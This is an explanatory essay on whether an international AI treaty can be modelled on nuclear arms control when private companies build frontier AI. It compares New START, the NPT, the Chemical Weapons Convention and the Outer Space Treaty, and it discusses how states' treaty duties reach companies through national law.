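# Can an International AI Treaty Follow the Nuclear Arms-Control Model When Private Companies Build the AI?

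## What do nuclear agreements limit, and what is proposed for AI?

Nuclear arms control is the set of agreements by which states limit how many nuclear weapons a country may hold, what kinds, and which countries may have them at all. Most of these agreements date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all the world's warheads. Several proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) take them as a model. Under these proposals, governments would promise one another to limit the most powerful AI systems and would accept checks on whether they comply. However, private companies build the most powerful AI, whereas nuclear weapons belong to governments. Whether the model can still work for AI depends partly on what the nuclear agreements require and from whom.

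### Treaties, parties and jurisdiction

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form" and governed by international law. Agreements with other titles, such as "protocol" or "convention", can also be treaties. A state becomes a party when it consents to be bound, often by ratification, a formal step that can come long after signature. The American and Russian presidents signed New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in April 2010. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, it entered into force in February 2011, after long discussion in both countries' legislatures.

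International organisations such as the United Nations can also conclude treaties. A separate 1986 convention covers those, according to a guide to the 1969 convention by the International Trade Centre, a UN agency. Neither convention provides for treaties with companies. A company can sign a contract with a government, but that does not make it a party to a treaty.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules for people, companies and activities and to enforce them. It rests mainly on territory, so a data centre in Texas is under US jurisdiction whoever owns it. A state may also regulate what its own companies do abroad, based on their nationality, though enforcement there is harder. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of these weapons, uses jurisdiction to help define where inspections are required. The inspection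 duty in its Article III covers nuclear activity on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". The state owes that duty to the other parties, and the people who run a reactor answer to the state.

### Treaties that cap arsenals

The debate about AI often conflates two kinds of nuclear agreement. One kind, the arms limitation treaty, caps or bans weapons that governments hold. The first such agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers in 1972. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and New START then cut long-range forces. In each agreement, Washington and Moscow made matching promises to each other about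 their own weapons.

New START allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, including non-deployed ones, according to the Atomic Archive's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) (2010)*. It also capped deployed warheads at 1,550. Warheads are hard to count because they sit out of sight on top of a missile. To deal with this, the 1991 treaty set a counting rule, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. Each missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type in a shared database, and each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number that type had ever carried in a flight test. Warheads that a government had never loaded could therefore count against its limit.

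Under New START, the United States and Russia verified each other's compliance themselves, without a neutral agency. Each told the other the number, type and location of its items covered by the treaty, and gave notice of changes. Each then checked the other's declarations with satellites and other remote sensors (the treaties call these "national technical means") and by sending inspectors to the other's bases. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes this system as cheaper and simpler than the one under START, but with the same components.

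No outside body dealt with breaches either. START had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission made up of the treaty's parties, which after the Soviet Union broke up were the United States, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. New START had a similar commission for its two parties. Governments could raise complaints in these commissions, but the commissions could not penalise anyone. A government that was still unsatisfied could stop complying or leave. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, counts both treaties among the casualties of a wider geopolitical breakdown.

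### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The NPT sets different obligations for nuclear-weapon states and for all other parties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. In Article I these five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help any other state make them. In Article II all other parties promise not to make or acquire them. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it contains no figures. Unlike New START, the NPT sets no ceiling on anyone's arsenal.

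The NPT does control a civilian technology. The same processes that make fuel for power stations can make material for bombs, and Article IV preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Each non-nuclear-weapon state therefore agrees to safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards apply to all such material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, at privately run plants as well as public ones. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

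Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, to accept such inspections, though all five have voluntarily accepted some.

The IAEA employs its own inspectors. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

If the IAEA finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. The Board can declare the state non-compliant and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The NPT itself contains no penalties. It also allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised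 its supreme interests.

Iran shows how much this inspection system depends on circumstances. The IAEA's Board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States and Israel have since attacked Iranian nuclear sites. In June 2026 the IAEA's Director General told the Board that fighting had halted all field inspections in Iran in February, and that the agency had since made only one routine visit, to the Bushehr power station.

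### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START, the last of the US–Russian arms limitation treaties, expired on 5 February 2026, and the two countries have had no binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces since. *After New START* (2026), an article on Military.com, dates the last such gap to the early 1970s.

Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep to New START's central limits for one more year, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty lapsed without a formal American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days later, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within those limits only as long as the United States did, a statement of intent that Russia can reverse at any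 time.

The Trump administration wants a new treaty that would also include China and cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. China has declined, and its disarmament ambassador said in February that the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals, must make cuts first. At the time, Fortune (2026) carried a Kremlin statement that US and Russian negotiators had agreed on the need to start new talks quickly. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, writes in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that ten months on, no negotiations are under way in any format.

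Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the declaration gave no timetable and did not mention arms reduction talks, and Putin conceded that nobody would have to comply with it. Kimball campaigns for disarmament and judges the summit harshly, but the record supports his complaint that the same three powers, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

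The NPT remains in force, with 191 parties and no expiry date, but it is struggling politically. The conference that reviews it every five years ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the final deadlock largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the American delegation insisted on and Iran refused. The nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters afterwards that the treaty's legal obligations remain, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next review is due in 2031.

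Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model of superpower arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers. An AI treaty modelled on nuclear agreements would borrow from arsenal caps that have lapsed and from a safeguards system that still operates in most of the world.

### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies build them. In the United States the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; in China they include Alibaba and DeepSeek. The two countries are well ahead of everyone else. Nuclear arms control centred on the United States and Russia, but McNamara places Russia some way behind in AI.

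Developers train AI models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, usually on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The processing power this takes is called compute, and the total is counted in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft AI treaty quotes an estimate that, as of 2025, about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The first of the 30 models was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

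The chips come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is another bottleneck. These suppliers are companies too, so private businesses are involved at every stage, from the factory equipment to the finished model.

McNamara writes that governments are responsible for the development, maintenance and safety of nuclear weapons, and keep them "strictly under lock and key". The US government has less control over the companies advancing AI. During the Cold War, according to McNamara, the American military often led technological development and civilian industry adapted the results. The military now relies much more on what civilian industry invents.

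A nuclear missile also has one possible owner and one purpose, whereas an AI company may sell the same model to hospitals, banks, students and the armed forces, and depends on those sales for its income. A missile is in one place at a time and satellites can photograph its silo, but a trained model is a set of files that people can copy. MIRI accepts that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so its draft concentrates on the chips.

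### The proposal and the objection

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is among the most detailed attempts to write an AI treaty on the nuclear model. It would start as an agreement between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, until people know how to build it safely. The parties would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone within their jurisdiction to do so. The draft borrows from both sorts of nuclear agreement. Its opening article is modelled on Article I of the NPT, its rules for gathering chips into declared sites and inspecting them draw on START, and its monitoring of facilities draws on the IAEA. In MIRI's view, the world has faced this kind of problem before, with nuclear weapons, and knows how to solve it.

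The objection is that the analogy fails because private companies build AI. When Washington and Moscow signed an arms limitation treaty, each made commitments about weapons it already owned and commanded. A government that signed an AI treaty would be promising how private developers will behave, though they have their own shareholders, customers and plans, and it does not own their models.

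## What is the objection about private companies?

A government that agrees to give up some of its missiles can comply by giving orders to its own armed forces. An American president who signed an AI treaty could not command OpenAI or Google in this way. The government would need laws, officials who understood the work well enough to apply them, and a way to convince China that every American company was obeying. China would have to do the same for its own companies. Developers would have strong commercial reasons to resist, and governments would have reasons to let them. Anyone outside the agreement could keep developing AI.

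Critics of the nuclear analogy have pointed to the private ownership of AI for years, usually as one difference among several. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison listed it first, writing that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas private companies are driving AI and are far ahead of any comparable government effort. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop were still making the same point, according to its March 2026 report (FAS, 2026).

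As a description of who builds AI, this is right. What it means for a treaty is harder to say, because the objection combines five claims:

1. Treaties bind states, so they cannot bind companies.
2. Governments lack the knowledge or the power to control their AI companies.
3. Work spread across private companies is harder to verify than missiles.
4. Commercial interests make governments unwilling to restrain these companies.
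5. There are too many actors, and more will join.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A government might have full legal power over its companies but not want to use it, or it might be willing to act but unable to prove to a rival that its companies were complying.

### Who owes the duty, and whose conduct it covers

The claim that treaties cannot reach companies appears most clearly in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a paper by Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) for the United Nations University. They compare four international bodies as possible models for governing AI, and list "Focused on States, not companies" among the IAEA's weaknesses because technology companies dominate the development of AI. They add that an AI treaty would need to include industry, for which they see little precedent. Their one recent example is the plastics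 treaty negotiations in Paris, which 190 industry representatives attended.

Attending the talks did not make the companies parties to a treaty, but a treaty can affect a company that is not a party to it. This is because a state can owe a duty under the treaty that concerns the company's conduct.

Under New START, the United States owed Russia a duty to keep its deployed warheads within the limit, and it owned those warheads itself. Under the NPT, the state owes the duty to accept safeguards, but where a plant is private, the inspectors check the work of a company's staff.

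Other agreements have the same structure. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the nuclear analogy misleads more than it helps. But they recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model, partly because it makes countries answer for what their companies do. Sanctions are similar. Wasil, Barnett, Gerovitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that when the UN Security Council imposes sanctions, each member state must put them into effect at home. Often it is a bank or an exporter, rather than the state, that has to change its conduct.

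Hausenloy and Dennis themselves say that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, relies on member states to enforce those standards within their own jurisdictions. This seems inconsistent with their remark about precedent, since many of the businesses that must follow aviation standards are private.

The first half of the claim is therefore correct, but the conclusion does not follow. A treaty between the United States and China would give OpenAI no duties towards China, but it could still oblige the United States to control what OpenAI does, normally through domestic law. The ban on superintelligence in MIRI's draft works this way.

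A critic could reply that this is no longer arms control in the usual sense. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) say in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that success in arms control entails limiting the behaviour of states. A promise to police companies is different and harder to keep, because a government acting in good faith can still break it if a company disobeys or hides what it is doing.

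### Knowledge and power

Whether governments can keep such a promise depends on what they know and what they can compel companies to do. AI's most consequential capabilities are coming from private laboratories and startups, often before regulators understand the problems they pose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. Officials who cannot tell what a new model might be able to do will struggle to write rules for it or notice when a company breaks them. Hausenloy and Dennis estimated in 2023 that only a few dozen leading experts were evaluating AI models, and any inspectorate would have to compete to hire people like them.

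The political scientist Ian Bremmer makes the strongest claim about companies' power. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, he calls the present arrangement "technopolar" because technology companies in effect hold sovereignty over their own digital territory at the expense of governments. He argues that businesses and individual technologists will largely determine the path AI takes. Klyman and Piliero make a more measurable argument, noting that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They write that even a government that imposed harsh restrictions would lack a monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how that advanced AI requires.

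Those figures show who builds the AI, but not who has the final say over it. Governments can ground airliners even though they build few of them. Bremmer's description also fails to distinguish governments that cannot regulate AI companies from those that have so far chosen not to. Cases in which a government tries to stop a company provide better evidence.

The contrast with nuclear weapons also overstates how much control states have had. States have imperfect control over their own armed forces, as Lamberth and Scharre note, and agreements can fail for that reason. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz, which ended the restraint. Both governments owned their bombers, so the problem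 can arise without private ownership, though private ownership probably makes it worse for AI.

### Software, secrecy and inspection

Several critics think the nuclear model fails on verification. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it is essentially software. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, requires materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium. These have measurable signatures, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them.

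Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, also objected to the IAEA comparison. He argued, among other things, that AI is intangible and dominated by private companies, according to *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Digital Watch's short summary of his article in the Bulletin.

These two reasons are distinct. Lamberth and Scharre are writing about military AI, which armed forces would own, and they find verification difficult there too. From the outside, a weapon that uses AI can look just like one that does not. If a permitted system differs from a banned one only in its software, a state could install an update after the inspectors leave, which would be far quicker than building another missile. Governments would therefore face much of the verification problem even if they nationalised every AI company.

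Private ownership complicates inspection because inspectors would have to enter commercial premises, where companies have secrets to protect from competitors as well as from foreign states. Hausenloy and Dennis note that developers rarely disclose much about their data, compute or models. But companies also advertise some things that a weapons programme would hide. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk about the treaty MIRI was then drafting, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher points out that companies often announce where their big data centres are because they are proud of them. He treats this as a reason to think inspectors could find the largest sites.

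Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training AI can take supercomputers with enormous processing power, but they reach their conclusion too quickly because they do not consider inspecting the machines. Other critics do consider it. Klyman and Piliero see the need for scarce physical inputs as the one helpful similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, with chips in place of enriched uranium. Hausenloy and Dennis also mention inspecting hardware, though they expect physical access to data centres to be hard to get.

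The strongest disagreement about chips comes from Michael Horowitz, the director of Perry World House, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They do not think chips meet that condition. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite tight controls, and better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer chips. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, inspectors could watch every declared data centre and still miss important work elsewhere.

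### Commercial interests

A government that could control its companies might still prefer not to. Most states are wary of regulating AI too aggressively in case innovation moves to another country, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Hausenloy and Dennis cite a Goldman Sachs prediction that AI could raise global GDP by almost $7 trillion, and they expect the United States to favour its own regulators over international ones. According to Horowitz and Kahn, developers often make more money by putting a model in as many hands as possible, which is the opposite of what a non-proliferation agreement would require.

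Scher, on the other side of the debate, shares this worry. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, covered a market of roughly $10 billion. Nvidia's stock market value alone was about $4 trillion when Scher spoke. The comparison is loose because market size and company value are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to support the worry.

However, commercial pressure does not always count against a treaty. The fear that companies will move abroad is a good reason for a country not to regulate alone, but a weaker reason to stay out of an agreement that also covers the countries they would move to. Hausenloy and Dennis describe AI development as a "tragedy of the commons", in which a developer who slows down only lets competitors get ahead, and they conclude that all developers would have to accept binding rules. This supports international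 limits, provided that enough countries take part.

Kissinger and Allison worry that competing companies will give too little weight to national interests. A government that shared this concern would have a reason to restrain its companies, regardless of the effect on their profits.

It is also unclear how much of the reluctance comes from private ownership. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. Company profits don't explain that difference. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues from nuclear history that states need to agree on what a threat is, and that it is credible, before they will act together. Stewart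 did not think that work on AI had yet established a credible path to global catastrophe. Governments that doubt the danger would hesitate to sign a treaty even if they owned the laboratories.

### How many actors would a treaty have to cover?

Klyman and Piliero write that AI development spans "tens of firms and countries". Lamberth and Scharre argue that the more widely a weapon spreads, the more nations must agree to control it. During the Cold War, arms control needed the agreement of only two superpowers, and where an agreement needed more members, the two could lead and others could follow. AI is so widespread, they think, that many actors would need to agree to any regulation of it.

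Their historical argument is about the number of countries, but the objection is about the number of companies. Fifty developers in one country create more work for that country's regulators, but they do not add any signatories to the treaty. Counted by country, which is what matters for negotiation, AI still looks fairly concentrated. Klyman and Piliero put the American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds, and say this would allow the two powers to decide what controls to place on advanced AI. Kissinger and Allison called the same two countries the only "AI superpowers" and saw a narrow window in which they could set guidelines.

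The chance to control AI through a few companies may not last. Horowitz and Kahn expect that a few firms will dominate the chip supply chain only temporarily, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. They also note that anyone can download and modify open models. If these models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, there is no small group of companies left to control. Klyman and Piliero add that many models just one generation behind the best are already free to download, and that users can cheaply remove their safety features.

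How serious this is depends on what the treaty is for. An agreement meant to stop criminals from misusing any capable model would already be too late for many existing models. MIRI's aim is narrower. It wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so last year's models matter less than the next ones. As long as the next ones need very large numbers of chips, few developers can build them, which is why MIRI's draft limits chips and compute. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, much as a country's first nuclear weapon does. But they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven, and do not think policy should rest on it.

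### What the critics want, and what a treaty advocate concedes

Few of these critics oppose international cooperation on AI. Kissinger and Allison set out the differences but still call for an agency comparable to the IAEA. They would start with national rules for companies and talks in which the American and Chinese presidents each explain how their country keeps its companies from exporting risks. Klyman and Piliero want mandatory risk assessments by companies and joint limits on behaviour, such as a pledge not to use AI in certain influence operations. Afina and Lewis would have national regulators approve AI products in stages, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and would add an international scientific body. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to work through existing standards organisations. All of them wrote before MIRI published its draft, and several were responding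 to the looser idea of an "IAEA for AI", which OpenAI's leaders promoted in 2023.

Scher, who wants a treaty on the nuclear model, accepts the factual part of the objection, and told the audience that private development of AI is "maybe one key disanalogy". Scher also named other differences, including that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and that people do not yet see it as a threat the way they see nuclear or chemical weapons. Scher thinks one difference works in the treaty's favour: a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that believed this would want to stop its own companies from building one, for its own sake.

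Scher therefore cites the precedents only to show that governments have done similar things "to some extent", so a treaty should not be a "total non-starter". This claim is weaker than critics sometimes assume. Scher does not offer the precedents as proof that a treaty would be easy, and admits that verifying a ban on AI research looks hard.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

The most systematic study of how people use this comparison is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) by Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that focus on AI risks or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain, then followed up their reference lists. The review excludes works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or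 only sought to extend existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. The remaining 43 works deal with the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation.

These works list much the same differences as the critics do. AI is intangible and progresses unusually fast. Private industry dominates it, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI is also very difficult to monitor, and there is no agreement on its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz also cites a 2023 Bulletin article by Rumtin Sepasspour as one of the critiques that stress the role of non-state actors in research and development. According to Hatz, Sepasspour also says that AI is a general-purpose technology and that its future course is fast and uncertain.

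Hatz argues that the comparison is still valuable because many of its uses do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. For example, nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry. One group of researchers has adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any country from trying to dominate through superintelligence.

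In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A plan for AI that favoured whoever was ahead could fail for the same reason. But bold ideas about AI are harder to dismiss because serious people once proposed such a plan, and Scher uses the precedents in much the same way.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the analogy is worthless, but it helps much less with designing a working treaty. A concept or a warning can be useful without anyone inspecting a data centre, whereas a treaty needs promises that governments can keep, checks that other governments will believe, and consequences for breaking the rules. Hatz recognises this, and writes that transferring a policy directly would require a close similarity that these other uses don't need.

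Hatz's choice of works also matters, because people who set out to draw lessons from nuclear history mostly think it has lessons to offer. The review describes their arguments but does not test whether any of their proposals would succeed. It also lists the role of private industry as one difference among several, without working out how that role would affect a treaty's duties or inspections.

Many of the works covered in the review reject copying any single institution and suggest combining parts of several. McNamara similarly finds some parallels in the history of arms control valuable and others irrelevant. Someone drafting a treaty would need to show only that each borrowed part still works when a company owns the chips, not that AI resembles nuclear weapons in general.

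## How does a treaty between states bind a company?

A treaty binds a company through the law of the country where the company operates. A government promises other governments that nobody on its territory will carry out a certain activity. Its legislature then bans the activity or requires a licence for it, officials inspect the businesses involved, and courts punish those that break the law. Lawyers call this national implementation. If the government fails to pass the law or enforce it, the other parties to the treaty can hold the government to account, but they have no claim against the company.

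Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so a government cannot excuse a breach by blaming its parliament or courts. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

### From the Chemical Weapons Convention to a plant owner

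The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful example because it covers a largely private industry and chemicals that mostly have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a solvent for inks and dyes, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. Suppose an American company makes it.

The treaty imposes duties on the United States, not on the company. Article I, as reproduced by the legal database PacLII, forbids each state party to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention bans. Article VII requires each state to "prohibit natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to a state, and to back that ban with criminal law. Companies are legal persons, so the ban must cover them.

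Governments must also oversee plants that follow the rules. Article VI requires them to ensure that people use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes anywhere under the state's jurisdiction or control, according to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a London non-profit that helps states write these laws. Each state sets up an office called a National Authority to deal with the other parties and with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The state must also tell the OPCW what laws it has passed.

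The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but President Clinton did not sign the implementing law until 21 October 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998). For the 18 months in between, the country was bound by the treaty but lacked the law it needed to comply fully.

The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* makes it a crime for any person, including a corporation, to knowingly develop, produce, own or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. An individual can go to prison for any number of years, and faces life imprisonment or execution if someone dies. A court can fine a company up to twice the gross profits from the crime and confiscate property used in it. The government can also seek civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation, and the president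 can take away an offender's right to export.

Making thiodiglycol for ink is still legal, because the act defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. This lets Congress ban chemical weapons without banning the industry that makes their ingredients. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. A company with far more thiodiglycol than its ink customers could need would have to justify the excess.

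The company must keep records and send reports to the government, which passes on the minimum that the OPCW needs. When the OPCW decides on a routine inspection, the government must notify the owner within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join them, presumably so that companies need not fear that an arms inspection will lead to a pollution fine.

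Congress also gave companies protections. For a plant like this one, the United States and the OPCW normally agree in writing on which areas, computers and records the inspectors may see, and the company can help prepare the agreement. Inspectors may not examine pricing, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. If they reveal a trade secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation, and once the company has made a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. AI companies would probably demand similar protections, since a stolen model could be worth far more than a chemical formula.

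If the United States failed to do any of this, other parties could raise the matter with the US government or at the OPCW, but they could not sue the plant's owner.

A company's home state has less duty to control what the company does abroad. Article VII requires a state to apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad, but only to natural persons (human beings, not companies). If the company opened a plant in another country, the government there would be mainly responsible for controlling it. An AI treaty with the same wording would leave control of an American company's data centre in the Persian Gulf to the host government, which might not be a party to the treaty.

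### How strict should the promise be?

International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the state's own. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Lund University lawyer Stoyanova (2025) describes exceptions drawn from the work of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A company's act counts as the state's if the company is using governmental powers given to it by law, or if it is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An AI developer that built a system on an army's instructions might meet the second condition, but one that trained a model to sell to the public would not. For ordinary commercial work, a state's responsibility therefore depends on what it promised to do about private conduct.

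The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit chemical weapons in its own law. A state that passes no such law is in breach even if nobody in the country ever makes a weapon, but one that passes the law and enforces it properly is probably not in breach just because a criminal secretly makes some. Other governments can check with little effort that the law exists by reading the statute, although the state may not enforce it.

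The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is stricter. It came out of a dispute about whether private companies should be in space. In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should carry out activities there. The United States wanted to allow private business there too, and undercut the proposal by chartering the Communications Satellite Corporation, according to Dula (1979), a history of the treaty's effect on free enterprise. The declaration of principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1963 did not include the Soviet ban.

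The two sides settled on what The Space Review, an online magazine, calls an "ingenious compromise". Companies could operate in space, but a state would answer for them. Under Article VI of the treaty, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. An American company therefore needs a federal licence to launch a rocket, and the government must continue to supervise its activities after the launch. Many lawyers read Article VI as making the state responsible for private space activity as if it were the state's own. On that reading, a government could not defend itself by showing it had been careful.

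This is an encouraging precedent for AI, because the Soviet Union, which had no private space companies, still agreed on a rule with the United States, which wanted them. But private spaceflight hardly existed in the 1960s, so the United States was accepting responsibility for an industry it expected to have. A similar AI treaty would make it responsible for some of the most valuable companies in the world.

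Under a duty of due diligence, by contrast, a state only has to take reasonable care. If it has done so, it is not in breach, even when a company causes harm. The idea is older than either treaty. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to attack the Union's merchant ships. Britain was neutral, but it failed to stop the ship from leaving despite warnings from American officials. In an 1871 treaty the two governments agreed that a neutral state must "use due diligence to prevent" the departure of such ships. The following year arbitrators decided that Britain had not done so and ordered it to pay $15.5 million, which it did.

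In a modern version, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a company that wants to mine the deep seabed to have a state sponsor. If the company breaks the rules and causes damage, the sponsor is not liable as long as its laws and administrative measures were "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance by persons under its jurisdiction". In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the standard of care expected of sponsors can change over time and should be higher for riskier activities.

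Due diligence would be the easiest of these promises for governments to make about AI, because they would not have to guarantee what their companies do. It would also reassure their rivals the least. If an American developer trained a forbidden model, Washington could still have kept its promise by taking reasonable care, which would be little comfort to Beijing. Strict responsibility, as in space law, would give Washington a stronger reason to watch its developers closely.

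However, responsibility mostly determines who has to make amends afterwards. MIRI fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, in which case amends would be useless. A treaty meant to prevent that would do better to list what each government must do in advance, such as licensing large training runs and admitting inspectors. The ban on superintelligence in MIRI's draft is close to the chemical weapons model, but the draft's basic promise does not make clear whether a government would be in breach if a company had deceived it.

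### What the US Constitution allows

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that courts cannot enforce some treaties until Congress passes a law to implement them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one such treaty. An AI treaty that imposed criminal penalties on companies would almost certainly need such a law too, so its supporters would have to win the Senate's consent and then get the law through both houses.

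Congress can normally pass laws only under the powers the Constitution gives it, and the states keep the rest. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court decided that a treaty can widen what Congress may do. Lower courts had struck down an earlier federal law protecting migratory birds, which had no treaty behind it. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that migrate between Canada and the United States, and Congress restricted hunting to carry it out. Missouri argued that hunting was a matter for the states, but the Supreme Court upheld the new law, reasoning that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws necessary to implement it.

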